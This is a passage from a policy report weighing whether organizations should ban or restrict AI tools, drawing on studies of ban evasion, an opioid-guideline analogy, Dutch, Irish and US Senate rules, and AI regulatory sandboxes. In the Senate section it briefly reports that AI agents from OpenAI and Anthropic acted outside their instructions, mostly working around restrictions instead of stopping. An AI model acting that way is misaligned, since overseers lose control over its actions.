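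*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early version that the 2024 paper replaced, found that the ban cut developers' chance of publishing a software release by 50 percent. That drop covered only the first two working days and only users who listed an employer or other organization. The paper's other measures of output didn't change significantly, so it doesn't show that the ban halved developers' output, a claim some readers may have seen.

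Kreitmeir and Raschky also found signs that people tried to get around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale, and the average increase over the week was 21 points. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, rose by roughly 10 percent, but only through its "bridges", which are harder for firewalls to detect. The data cover the whole country and don't show how many people succeeded or whether any of them were using ChatGPT for work.

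Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They found that productivity fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, and by about 15 percent among novices. This implies that the ban wasn't easy for everyone to evade, because if all the developers had quickly installed a VPN, they would have had little reason to produce less.

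The two studies disagree about beginners, and the length of time they cover explains only part of the difference. Bonabi and colleagues report similar overall results when they look only at the first week, the period in which Kreitmeir and Raschky saw less experienced users improve. But the two studies also define experience differently, use different comparison countries and count output differently. Bonabi and colleagues checked the first week separately because they assumed few people would have a VPN by then, but searches for VPNs jumped that week. The ban may therefore have harmed developers more than Bonabi and colleagues estimate.

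### Bans by employers

An employer can discipline staff who evade a ban, but it can't block ChatGPT on their own phones. The best evidence on employers' bans comes from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), a study based on a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. About 6 percent said their employer explicitly prohibited chatbots. Among workers in the same occupation with similar characteristics, those under a ban used chatbots at roughly a third of the baseline rate.

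The true effect could be larger or smaller. The question was whether workers had ever used a chatbot for work, so some of the remaining third may have stopped when the ban began. Others may have hidden their use, though they had less reason to lie because the invitation came through Statistics Denmark rather than their employer. Employers may also be more likely to ban chatbots where staff had little use for them anyway. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that everyone ignores bans.

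Men and women respond to bans differently. Humlum and Vestergaard found that women used chatbots less than men, and that about 80 percent of this gap remained in workplaces that banned chatbots, even though far fewer people there used them. They cite an experiment at a Norwegian business school in which male students were more likely than female students to say they would keep using AI after a ban (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024, *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*). With AI allowed, 87 percent of the men and 83 percent of the women planned to use it, according to ggd.world. A ban may mostly stop people who were already inclined to be careful.

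Other studies have looked only at people who use AI, which limits what they can show about bans. Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, surveyed 224 European workers who used ChatGPT at work and found no sign that the type of employer policy affected how they used it. The sample did not include anyone who had given up ChatGPT because of a ban. The study does suggest why unapproved use can be riskier than approved use. Users in organizations with a policy knew more about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, although most users knew little. Some business versions of ChatGPT also keep customers' data out of training by default, and someone evading a ban may not have that protection.

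The size of the added danger is uncertain. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites IBM research in which one organization in five had suffered a breach due to shadow AI, and organizations with a lot of it paid on average $670,000 more per breach. But those organizations may have weak security in other ways too. A ban that cuts use by two thirds could still raise the total risk if the remaining use is much more dangerous.

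### Contractors, older methods and people who wait

When an organization forbids a use of AI, contractors can still do the forbidden work where the organization can't see it. M-25-21 still applies when a contractor runs the AI for an agency, but a block on the agency's own network doesn't cover a consultant's laptop. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the fee for a report to the Australian government that contained apparent AI-generated errors, including invented references. Deloitte disclosed its use of generative AI only in the corrected version. The work hadn't gone to Deloitte because of a ban, but the case shows that a client may not know what tools a contractor uses. Nobody seems to have measured how often internal AI rules lead organizations to contract out the forbidden work.

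Staff who obey a ban often go back to their old method, which has its own error rate, as the HHS refugee office's handmade records did. A fair assessment compares the tool's error rate with the old method's, not with zero. Sometimes the old method works better, as it did for the Italian beginners in the first days of Italy's ban.

Going back to the old way is also much harder for some workers than for others. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, one participant who was expected to follow a meeting and its chat at the same time described having to press "a bunch of buttons" to find a message while colleagues waited. Three participants got around restrictions by using AI on a personal laptop, and one, to whom colleagues sometimes report, had "turned a blind eye" to unauthorized use that seemed responsible.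 Three people can't show how common these workarounds are, but obeying the ban would have made them work more slowly than their sighted colleagues.

If a ban slows the work, the public waits longer. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users in Denmark saved an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours. If half the staff in an office would have used chatbots, a ban would reduce its capacity by about 1.4 percent. An office that receives 1,000 applications a week, and could just keep up with them using chatbots, would then handle only 986, so after a year 728 more people would be waiting. An office with enough spare capacity would have no queue. The savings figure dates from 2024, and today's tools can do much more, so the loss may now be larger.

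### The opioid guideline that became a limit

Medicine has an unusually well-documented case of advice turning into hard limits. In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain, by Deborah Dowell, Tamara Haegerich and Roger Chou. It was voluntary and meant for primary care doctors treating adults, and it excluded active cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. It measured doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), which put different opioids on one scale. It advised doctors to reassess benefits and risks before raising a patient's dose to 50 MME a day or more, and to either avoid raising it to 90 or "carefully justify" doing so. For short-term pain, it suggested that three days' supply would often be enough and that patients would rarely need more than seven.

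Pharmacies, insurers and states turned these numbers into rules. In 2017 CVS announced a seven-day limit for patients new to opioids, and in 2018 Walmart announced a limit of seven days and 50 MME a day for first prescriptions for acute pain. Medicare officials proposed in 2018 that pharmacies reject prescriptions at 90 MME a day unless the insurer approved an exception. After objections, they let pharmacists override the block once they had consulted the doctor. By late 2018 more than 30 states had some kind of law on opioid prescribing, though not all came from the guideline. Massachusetts, for example, enacted its seven-day limit the day before the CDC published the guideline.

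A pharmacy computer can easily enforce a limit of 90 MME, but it can't assess whether a doctor has carefully justified a higher dose. The exception for justified doses therefore tended to disappear as the advice moved from the CDC to the pharmacy counter. The threshold was about raising a dose, but some doctors and insurers also applied it to patients who had been taking more than that for years.

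In March 2019 more than 300 health professionals and researchers, including three former White House drug policy directors, wrote to the CDC about patients whose doctors had cut off or sharply reduced their medication. The next month the three people who wrote the guideline published *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The article criticized some policies that cited the guideline but went beyond its recommendations, listing rigid limits on dose and duration, abrupt reductions, and applying the guideline to patients it didn't cover, such as those with cancer pain. It also pointed out that the guideline didn't support stopping opioids suddenly.

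Agnoli and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2021) followed 113,618 Americans on stable, fairly high doses of opioids. Patients whose doses fell by at least 15 percent had 9.3 emergency or hospital visits for overdose or withdrawal per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 for the others. For mental health crises, the rates were 7.6 and 3.3. Oliva and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2020) studied about 1.4 million veterans and reported that stopping opioids was associated with death from overdose or suicide, most strongly among those who had taken them longest.

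A 2020 study by Coffin and colleagues looked directly for displacement among 602 publicly insured patients in San Francisco. Those whose opioid prescriptions had stopped went on to use heroin and other people's opioids more often. The patients were a convenience sample recalling events from up to several years earlier. Other patients had trouble finding a doctor. In a study published in 2019, Lagisetty and colleagues called 194 Michigan clinics posing as a patient who took opioids for chronic pain, and about 41 percent of the clinics said they wouldn't prescribe them.

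Researchers still dispute how much of the harm came from cutting doses. A doctor may lower a dose because the patient is already misusing the drug or becoming depressed, and such patients would do worse anyway. Records don't capture all of these reasons, so statistical adjustments may miss them. Larochelle and colleagues (2022) used insurance records from nearly 200,000 people to imitate a clinical trial and found a much smaller difference. About 1.1 percent of patients whose doses fell had an overdose or suicide event within 11 months, compared with just under 1 percent of those whose doses stayed the same. Their estimate for sudden stopping was too imprecise to be conclusive.

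How much harm came from overinterpreting the guideline is even less certain. Oliva's data predate it, and none of these studies shows whether doctors lowered doses because of a rule, fear of investigators or medical judgment. High-dose prescribing was already declining before 2016, though Bohnert and colleagues found that it fell about twice as fast afterwards. Supporters of the restrictions can point out that overdose risk rises with dose, and that patients who never start long-term opioids avoid that risk. US overdose deaths kept rising after 2016, but illicit fentanyl drove most of the increase and might have spread regardless of what doctors prescribed.

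The CDC revised the guideline in November 2022. It removed the dose and duration figures from its main recommendations, although 50 MME still appears in the supporting text. It also warned insurers, health systems and governments not to treat the recommendations as inflexible standards, and advised doctors against abrupt reductions unless a patient's life is in danger. State laws containing the earlier numbers stayed in force until legislatures changed them.

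### When displacement is small

Displacement is far from inevitable. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks. Researchers had looked for displacement 574 times and found it in 26 percent of cases. In 27 percent, crime also fell in places or categories the measure didn't cover. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in the targeted crime.

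That is good evidence against assuming that a blocked risk always reappears somewhere else, but evading an AI rule on a personal phone is easier than finding a new house to burgle. Displacement probably depends heavily on how much effort evasion takes, so the same ban could work well for software that runs only on the organization's servers and badly for a free website. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organizations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices, so Italians who evaded the national ban may have done so mainly at home.

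It also matters whether people already depend on what the rule forbids. The studies of harm from opioid restrictions mostly concern patients who had taken the drugs for months or years. A seven-day limit on a first prescription affects people who don't yet depend on the drugs, though it may leave some of them in pain. By analogy, a ban on an AI tool that nobody has tried should push less risk elsewhere than a ban on one that a team uses every day. Samsung's initial ban on ChatGPT may be an example of a ban that worked while it lasted. After lifting it, the company found that three engineers in its semiconductor division had entered sensitive information, according to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023). The timing suggests that the ban had prevented some leaks, though Samsung might not have noticed earlier ones.

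A rule can also reduce total risk by covering the substitutes. "No ChatGPT" doesn't cover other chatbots, whereas "no patient records in any outside system" applies to phones, rival tools and, if their contracts repeat it, contractors. Staff can still break the broader rule, but moving the records to another outside system wouldn't comply with it.

Offering an approved tool removes one reason to evade a ban, but it doesn't end unapproved use. In the 48,000-person study that *Detecting Shadow AI* cites, 70 percent of employees who regularly used AI used free public tools and 42 percent used tools their employer provided, so some must have used both. Even among executives and senior managers, 93 percent said they used unapproved tools in the American survey that *Journal of Accountancy* reports, so some of them were probably evading rules they were supposed to enforce.

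## Deciding whether to keep a rule stricter than the mandate

Displacement weakens the case for a strict rule but doesn't settle whether to keep it. An organization may have good reasons to demand more than its mandate does, and reviewers should consider those reasons before recommending that it drop the extra requirement.

### Why an organization might want a stricter rule

An agency can lift an unnecessary ban next month, but it can't get a patient's records back once a clerk has pasted them into a public chatbot. When a use could cause permanent harm, wrongly allowing it may do far more harm than wrongly refusing it, so an official who leans toward refusing such uses may be serving the agency well.

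Permanent harm also makes it worth waiting for evidence. Suppose a tool has an 80 percent chance of being sound and providing 10 units of benefit a month, and a 20 percent chance of having a hidden fault that causes 300 units of permanent harm and no benefit. Over two years, launching it now is worth 132 units on average (0.8 × 240 − 0.2 × 300). If the agency waits six months, and other agencies have found out by then whether the fault exists, it will launch only a sound tool and gain 144 units on average (0.8 × 180). If the agency could repair most of the damage, so that the fault caused only 100 units of harm, launching now would be worth 172 units and waiting would be a mistake.

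Waiting also fails if nobody learns anything in the meantime. After six months the agency would face the same gamble with less time left to benefit, and the average would drop to 84. Agencies will end up in this position if they all wait for one another. A two-month trial on closed cases that exposed the fault would be worth 176, before subtracting its cost. An official who wants to wait for evidence therefore often has a good reason to allow a careful trial.

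An organization may also have nobody who can supervise the tool. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, five of them dangerous, the agency would benefit from approving them all if an incident did 1,000 units of harm. If an incident did 20,000 units of harm, approving them all would lose an average of 119 units per proposal. In that case, the agency should refuse everything until it has someone who can identify the five dangerous proposals. It would then gain 80 units from each of the other 95.

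In *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews 2026), Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, says that IT offices in the US Congress approved chatbots without providing much training, and that many staffers had never written a prompt. Her foundation supplies that training, so she has an interest in saying it is missing, but her account is plausible. Some members of Congress have banned AI from their offices. Staff can't easily learn to supervise a tool they never use, so an office that bans AI because its staff are untrained also needs a plan to train them, or the reason for the ban will never go away.

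Many mandates also set only a minimum. OMB wrote one set of safeguards for every agency, though a veterans' hospital faces dangers that a mapping office doesn't. Mandates can become outdated too. OMB issued M-25-21 in April 2025, when AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, were less common in offices than they are now. An official who adds a rule about agents may be covering a risk that OMB hadn't considered.

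### The Dutch and Irish defaults

The Dutch and Irish governments both told public bodies to refuse some or all generative AI unless someone made a case for it. The Dutch rule came first, in a December 2023 letter to parliament in which State Secretary Van Huffelen set out a provisional position for national government organizations (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2023). A quick survey of eight organizations had found many officials already experimenting with tools like ChatGPT.

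Van Huffelen wrote that tools without a government contract, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, generally couldn't be shown to comply with privacy and copyright law. In principle, organizations were not to use them where doing so risked breaking the law, unless both provider and user could demonstrate compliance. Two of her reasons concerned harm that is hard to reverse. Providers might reuse what officials typed to adjust their models, which could expose sensitive information, and people had very little power to see, correct or delete their data. She said a definitive position would have to wait for experience with responsible use, and promised a review at the end of 2024.

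She insisted that this was not a categorical ban and only repeated existing law. That was mostly true of the rule on uncontracted tools, but she also required a data protection risk assessment and an algorithm risk assessment for each use, even in a pilot. EU data protection law requires a full assessment only when the processing is likely to pose a high risk. Officials had also proposed softer wording. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Concept-standpunt gebruik online generatieve AI Rijksoverheid*, a letter from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes a draft that would only have discouraged online generative AI for the time being.

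The Irish public service guidelines, updated in May 2025, go further than the Dutch default, which covered only uncontracted tools. They recommend that access to generative AI tools in general be "restricted by default", with exceptions for an approved business case. They also recommend that staff not use them until their department has assessed the risks, written a usage policy and taught staff about safe use.

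Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who studies public procurement, defends both defaults in *GenAI in the public sector*. He worries about staff using free chatbots and about suppliers slipping AI features into software that agencies already have, and he thinks a single bad decision could cause a major scandal for a government. A default prohibition requires whoever wants the tool to carry out the impact assessment, and they will probably end up choosing a product with proper safeguards instead of whatever is free. Otherwise, nobody has to think about the risk until something goes wrong.

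The argument is a good one for free tools, where the agency can't negotiate terms. It's weaker for tools under contract, which the Irish wording also restricts. Sanchez-Graells admits that a general prohibition is hard to monitor and enforce, and he gives no evidence that either default prevented harm. He also assumes that organizations with a good use for AI will go through the process, but some may give up.

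Dutch organizations did find the process a burden. In April 2025 Van Huffelen's successor, F.Z. Szabó, replaced the provisional position with the *Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI*, which applies to every level of government. According to the ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), Szabó replaced it because government organizations had found the old text unclear on some points and often too restrictive, and had since learned more from pilots.

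| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on consumer terms | Off limits where there is a legal risk, unless provider and user demonstrate compliance | Off limits |
| Tools under contract | Two assessments for each use, then advice from the chief information officer and data protection officer | Allowed after a suitable risk analysis, with supplier terms on data sharing, retention and retraining |
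| Trials | Same rules as other uses | New systems allowed outside live operations, without sensitive or confidential data |
| Next review | End of 2024 | No date, but open to change when new insights require it |

Computable, a Dutch trade publication, described the new policy as relaxed. The rules on contracted tools and trials were relaxed, but the rule on consumer tools lost its exception and became stricter because, the ministry explained, officials can't make agreements with the suppliers of those tools. The review therefore kept the most defensible part of the original rule and reduced the part that burdened everyone else. Sanchez-Graells was apparently unaware of the change. He quoted the 2023 text from another ministry's guidance, last updated in December 2024, although Szabó had already replaced that text. Many officials who rely on similar guidance probably make the same mistake.

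Nothing seems to have replaced the Irish guidelines. The legal directory Legal 500 (2026) still cited them in its September 2026 guide to Irish AI law, though only for their definition of AI. That citation doesn't show how many departments still restrict access. The guidelines require paperwork to be finished before any use begins, so a department that never does its risk assessment could restrict access indefinitely.

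### The Senate's rule on AI agents

The US Senate has loosened its rules on AI chatbots in stages. In 2023 it allowed three chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. A framework from October 2025 separated tools for non-sensitive data from tools for official data. In March 2026 the Senate chief information officer's office approved Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for official data.

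The Senate hasn't extended this to agents. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) cites an NPR report that Senate policy explicitly bars tools that can access internal drives, email or Teams chats on their own.

The evidence for an explicit ban is thin. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the March memo in full, and the memo doesn't mention agents. It describes one product, reassuring staff that Copilot Chat doesn't search drives, email or Teams chats on its own. Chen attributes very similar words to Senate rules, so someone may have turned a reassurance into a prohibition. But the Senate's AI policy isn't public and could contain a ban that the memo doesn't repeat. Wilson wrote in *Keeping Pace* in spring 2026 that neither chamber had formally approved agents, which leaves a staffer who wants to use one in much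 the same position as a ban would.

Permanent harm, lack of skill and the value of waiting all give the Senate good reason to be careful. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported cases of their own agents acting outside their instructions. Anthropic said that in most of its cases the agent worked around a restriction instead of stopping, though it considered the impact minimal. The reports are credible because the companies have little to gain from publicizing such failures. The reports don't show how often an agent would misbehave on ordinary office work. But the companies know their agents better than any Senate office does, and an agent with access to a senator's email could send something that nobody can take back.

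The "no agents" rule is less clearly right. Wilson distinguishes agents embedded in an application, such as Copilot in Word, from autonomous agents that can run an entire workflow with nobody present. The March memo tells staff they may see Copilot in Word and Excel, so by her definition the Senate already allows one kind of agent. The Defense Department based its rule on data instead. Wilson reports that its personnel built more than 103,000 semi-autonomous agents in about five weeks, all for unclassified work.

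Two cases from Congress show why the data a tool can read matters more than the type of tool. Zack Florman, an aide to a House member, used his own Gemini subscription for a side project, a bot that watches public House websites and alerts staff to updates, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). Another aide loaded years of text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Florman's bot could hardly leak anything, while the other aide had moved private conversations with reporters onto an outside service. A rule about what a tool may read would distinguish the two cases, which a rule against agents might not do.

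### When a ban lowers total risk

Whether a ban makes an organization safer depends on the share of uses that move to unapproved tools (*d*) and how many times as risky a use becomes when it moves (*k*). If all the other uses stop, the total risk after the ban is *d* × *k* times the risk before it, so the ban lowers risk only when *d* × *k* is below 1.

Suppose *d* is 0.3, close to the third of normal use that remained in Danish workplaces with a ban. If the uses that move become twice as risky (*k* = 2), total risk falls by 40 percent. If they become four times as risky, it rises by 20 percent. Total risk is unchanged when *k* is about 3.3.

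If staff who obey the ban go back to an older method that is half as risky as the tool, their 70 percent of uses add 0.35 to the total risk. With *k* at 2, the ban then reduces risk by 5 percent instead of 40 percent.

The organization also loses work under the ban. Suppose that without it, staff would use a tool 1,000 times a month, and each use would be worth 10 units and do 8 units of harm on average. A third option is an approved tool with limits. Assume it costs 1,000 units a month in licenses, training and checks, and cuts the average harm per use to 2 units. Staff make 700 uses with it, give up 200 that the limits forbid, and take the other 100 to unapproved tools that are twice as risky as free use.

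| Rule | Value of work | Expected harm | Running cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Ban, *k* = 2 | 3,000 | 4,800 | 0 | −1,800 |
| Ban, *k* = 4 | 3,000 | 9,600 | 0 | −6,600 |
| Approved tool with limits | 8,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Even if the ban cuts harm by 40 percent, it prevents 3,200 units of harm and gives up 7,000 units of work. The approved tool does best only because it is safer. If it were as risky as free use, its net value would be −200 and the organization would have wasted its money.

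The ban loses here because an average use is worth more than the harm it does. When that is true, a blanket ban loses whatever the values of *d* and *k*. Each use that stops loses more value, on average, than the harm it prevents, and each use that moves becomes more dangerous. A ban can win when the harm is larger than the value. If staff can't evade the ban at all, that condition is enough, but if *d* is 0.3 and *k* is 2, the harm has to be more than 1.75 times the value.

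That favors strict rules on tools that depend on the organization's own systems. An agent that searches the Senate's drives needs a login, which a staffer can't supply from a personal phone, so *d* is low for such tools. It probably isn't zero, because the aide with the text messages got around this by exporting his own data. Averages can also hide a rare disaster. Eight units per use might mean one 80,000-unit incident in every 10,000 uses, and an organization that couldn't survive that incident is right to give it extra weight.

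Some offices have tried versions of the third option. The Dutch province of Zuid-Holland built its own assistant as a safe alternative to ChatGPT, according to Security Management's *Overheid stelt nieuwe spelregels op voor gebruik generatieve AI*. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets her staff use AI to improve their work but not to write final products such as floor speeches, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. They must take training and can't upload constituents' personal information, and the office makes unannounced checks. She said she didn't want to pretend her young staff wouldn't experiment. Staff don't always know or follow the limits, though. A press secretary in an office with tighter rules than others found her own assistant breaking its rules, and House and Senate staff often didn't know their chamber's rules.

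### When the numbers are missing

An organization considering a ban will rarely know *d*, *k* or the harm per use, and it may only be able to guess at the value of the lost work. It can still estimate a range for each and check whether the decision changes within those ranges.

Counting visits to unapproved tools from work devices gives a minimum for *d*, because it misses use on personal phones. An anonymous survey of recent use, with a similar office for comparison, should give a better estimate. *k* is harder to measure, but the reviewer can calculate the value above which a ban raises total risk, which is 10 when *d* is 0.1 and 1.7 when *d* is 0.6. To judge whether *k* is above that value, the reviewer can ask what staff paste into unapproved tools and whether the provider may keep it. If staff were already using the same free chatbot at their desks, *k* is probably close to 1, although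 it may be higher if the careful people stop first.

A record with no incidents gives only a maximum for the expected harm. After 1,000 uses without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. If each incident causes 5,000 units of harm, the average could be anywhere from near zero to 15 units per use. The estimate of lost work also has a range, from only the trials that were ready to start to every idea that people dropped, as in the example of Bureau A.

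In the example above, each use is worth 10 units, so a range of zero to 15 for the harm leaves the decision open. *d* and *k* can't settle the decision if the harm is below 10. The organization should therefore try to find out how harmful the uses are, and the limited trial that some officials would like to refuse may be the best way to do that. If the same option is better at both ends of every range, the organization doesn't need more precise estimates.

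### A test for the added strictness

A reviewer can put five questions to the person responsible for a rule that goes beyond its mandate. A rule that passes may still not be worth keeping once its benefits are weighed against its drawbacks, but if it fails, nobody can explain why it should stay.

1. Is the strictness deliberate? The official should be able to name the clause that the rule goes beyond. Van Huffelen only partly passes, because she presented her position as existing law while adding assessments to it. If the Senate's bar on agents comes from the description of Copilot, it fails.
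2. Is it reasoned? Somebody should have written down an argument that others can dispute. The Dutch ministry published the legal advice behind its 2023 position, whereas outsiders can't check the Senate's reasons because its policy is secret.
3. Does it aim at a named harm? "AI is risky" is too vague to show which uses the rule should leave alone. "The provider may reuse what staff type" is specific, and it explains why the Dutch treat consumer tools differently from tools under contract.
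4. Is it open to exceptions? The Irish guidelines allow an approved business case, but an exception counts only if someone has the authority to grant it and answers in reasonable time.
5. Is it due for review? The rule needs a date and some idea of what evidence would change it. Van Huffelen's review at the end of 2024 led to a new text by April 2025. That text has no review date, so the next review depends on somebody deciding that circumstances have changed.

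## Rewriting the mandate or the internal rule

An internal rule that goes beyond its mandate needs rewriting if nobody can justify it. Sometimes the mandate does too, because its wording misled careful people. OMB can correct a confusing definition for every agency at once, but only an agency can fix its own delays, such as a request that sits in an inbox for three months.

### Clearer drafting

In November 2023, OMB asked for comments on a draft of its first AI memo, which became M-24-10. Stanford RegLab (2023), a university group that works with government agencies on data projects, sent a letter that praised much of the draft but objected to its scope. Pahlka signed the letter, so it isn't independent support for her warnings.

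The draft classed AI as "rights-impacting" if its output served as "a basis" for a decision that significantly affected, for example, access to government benefits or services. AI with that label required public consultation, notices, appeals and a way to choose a human instead. OMB hadn't defined benefits or services, so the signers listed what the words could cover, including campsite permits, the price a postal clerk charges for a package, and roughly 40,000 research grant applications a year. Their extreme case was Pahlka's postal example, in which people could opt out of having a machine read an address.

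The signers also proposed replacement wording, and much of the final memo of March 2024 resembled it.

| Draft, November 2023 | RegLab's proposal | Final memo, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is "a basis" for a decision | "the principal basis" | "a principal basis" |
| AI would "meaningfully influence" outcomes in listed areas | "substantially influence" | "significantly influence" |
| Covers decisions on government benefits or services | Only significant ones, or a definition | Only critical ones |
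| After negative feedback, agencies "must consider not deploying the AI" | Agencies consider what the feedback implies | Agencies shouldn't use the AI if they conclude that it would do more harm than good |

RegLab may not deserve the credit, because other people also commented on the draft. OMB's choice of "a principal basis" over "the principal basis" matters when, for example, an agency gives equal weight to an AI score and an interview. The agency could say that neither one was "the principal basis", but both can meet the test as OMB worded it.

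The new wording excluded the extreme case, since a machine that reads an address isn't a principal basis for any decision about a person's rights, but misreadings continued. OMB kept "a principal basis" in M-25-21, and two years later OPM still found agencies treating any AI in hiring as high-impact, while HHS hardly used the label. Narrowing a definition exempts harmless uses, but it also makes it easier for influential tools to avoid the safeguards.

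The same split appears in Europe. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups about the AI Act. Participants described an atmosphere of uncertainty and fear. The paper records companies avoiding AI or high-risk products, as well as vague or deliberately incomplete compliance. Both reactions fit the earlier model of how organizations respond to an uncertain standard. The study can't show how common either reaction is, because the sample is small and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the work and gave the researchers access to its network. But the civil society groups, which didn't want the Act weakened, also asked for timely guidance.

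Under the European Commission's drafting standard, people affected by a law should easily understand its goal, who must do what and when, how it fits with existing duties, how to comply, and what happens if they don't. Whoever drafts an AI mandate could ask a few mid-level officials these questions before issuing it. If one of them answers "we would have to ban the tool", the text can still be fixed easily.

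### Worked determinations

Whoever writes a mandate can also classify real uses, as OPM did for hiring. An official who fears blame can then cite the classification instead of defending their own interpretation. The AI Act similarly requires the Commission to publish practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that aren't.

People can treat examples as rules, though. RegLab's signers cite a case from Pahlka's work in which modern GPS satellites got outdated software because somebody mistook an off-hand example in policy guidance for a requirement. OMB or OPM could reduce this risk by giving pairs of examples that lie close to the line, since a single example of a forbidden use doesn't show officials where the permitted ones begin. For instance, a tool that sorts benefit claims by the date they arrived probably isn't high-impact, but one that sorts them by predicted fraud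 may well be.

### Waivers and pilots

Exceptions let a mandate stay strict in general but be relaxed where strictness would do harm. M-25-21 has two exceptions: the chief AI officer's power to waive a minimum practice and the exemption for pilots. RegLab's signers thought the 2023 draft relied too much on such exceptions. In their view, an official who waives a requirement risks scrutiny or sanctions, so a broad rule with exceptions will still apply broadly in practice.

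M-25-21 probably still has this problem. Chief AI officers must track the waivers they grant and report them to OMB, which is sensible because secret waivers would be worse, but they need not report the requests they refuse. A low number of waivers could therefore mean that the minimum practices suit nearly every use, or that officials are afraid to grant waivers. OMB could ask agencies to publish how many pilots and waivers staff requested and how many they got, which would make refusals as visible as approvals.

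OMB limits pilots "in scale and duration" but doesn't specify how many people or months. An official could cut a trial to two weeks, which is too short to learn much, or keep renewing it until it becomes the agency's normal practice without the safeguards. A mandate could set a default, such as six months and one office, and let agencies justify exceptions.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Under the AI Act, a company can develop and test a system in a regulatory sandbox for a limited time, supervised by a national authority and following a plan agreed with it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), the authority can't fine the company for breaking the Act if the company follows its guidance in good faith, though the company remains liable for any damage to others. The company can also use the paperwork as evidence of compliance. A compliance officer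 who would otherwise have to guess what the law means could find the regulator's guidance more useful than the protection from fines.

Very few companies have had that chance. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) found that one of 27 member states had an operational sandbox in May 2026. Ahern's *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) gives the same count from August 2025. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a note for the European Parliament, repeats Ahern's count and identifies the country as Spain. The Future of Life Institute had already called Denmark's sandbox operational in May 2025, so people disagree about what counts as operational.

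Nobody seems to have published a newer count, and the number may be lower in late 2026. Spain closed its first sandbox on 12 June, and new calls for applicants are still to come. The amended text in *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives member states until August 2027 to set up a sandbox, or lets them join another country's.

Spain's AI sandbox received 44 applications, and 11 systems completed it, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). Participants received training, adapted their systems and then had their compliance checked. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, turned what it learned into public guides on the high-risk requirements. The guides may matter more than the 11 systems, because any company can read them while the technical standards are late.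 However, the ministry was describing its own project and did not compare participants with companies outside the sandbox.

Germany only simulated a sandbox, and its experience was less encouraging. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), from the federal network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur) and its partners, describes about five months of work with two medical device companies. Neither had test data it could legally use, so no technical testing took place. The hardest questions came from overlaps between the AI Act, medical device law and data protection law, so clarifying the AI Act alone wouldn't have settled them. The project also found that companies often expect more than guidance, but the authority doesn't act as their lawyer. It recommended admitting only cases whose legal uncertainty a lawyer couldn't simply resolve. A firm whose compliance officer had misread a clear provision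 would not be admitted and would need a lawyer instead.

The best numbers in favor of sandboxes come from British finance. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies that completed testing in the UK financial regulator's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and that authorization took 40 percent less time. But the regulator chose the participants, and investors might have backed the same firms anyway. The amount of money raised also doesn't measure customer safety.

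Another worry is how authorities use sandbox results. The CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026) collects the views of researchers, regulators and lawyers. They want sandboxes to report failures as well as successes, and argue that the findings should improve guidance and shouldn't automatically justify weaker safeguards. One contributor pointed out that a sandbox usually has no hypothesis or repeatable method. Eleven systems that caused no harm under close supervision are poor evidence that the supervision was unnecessary.

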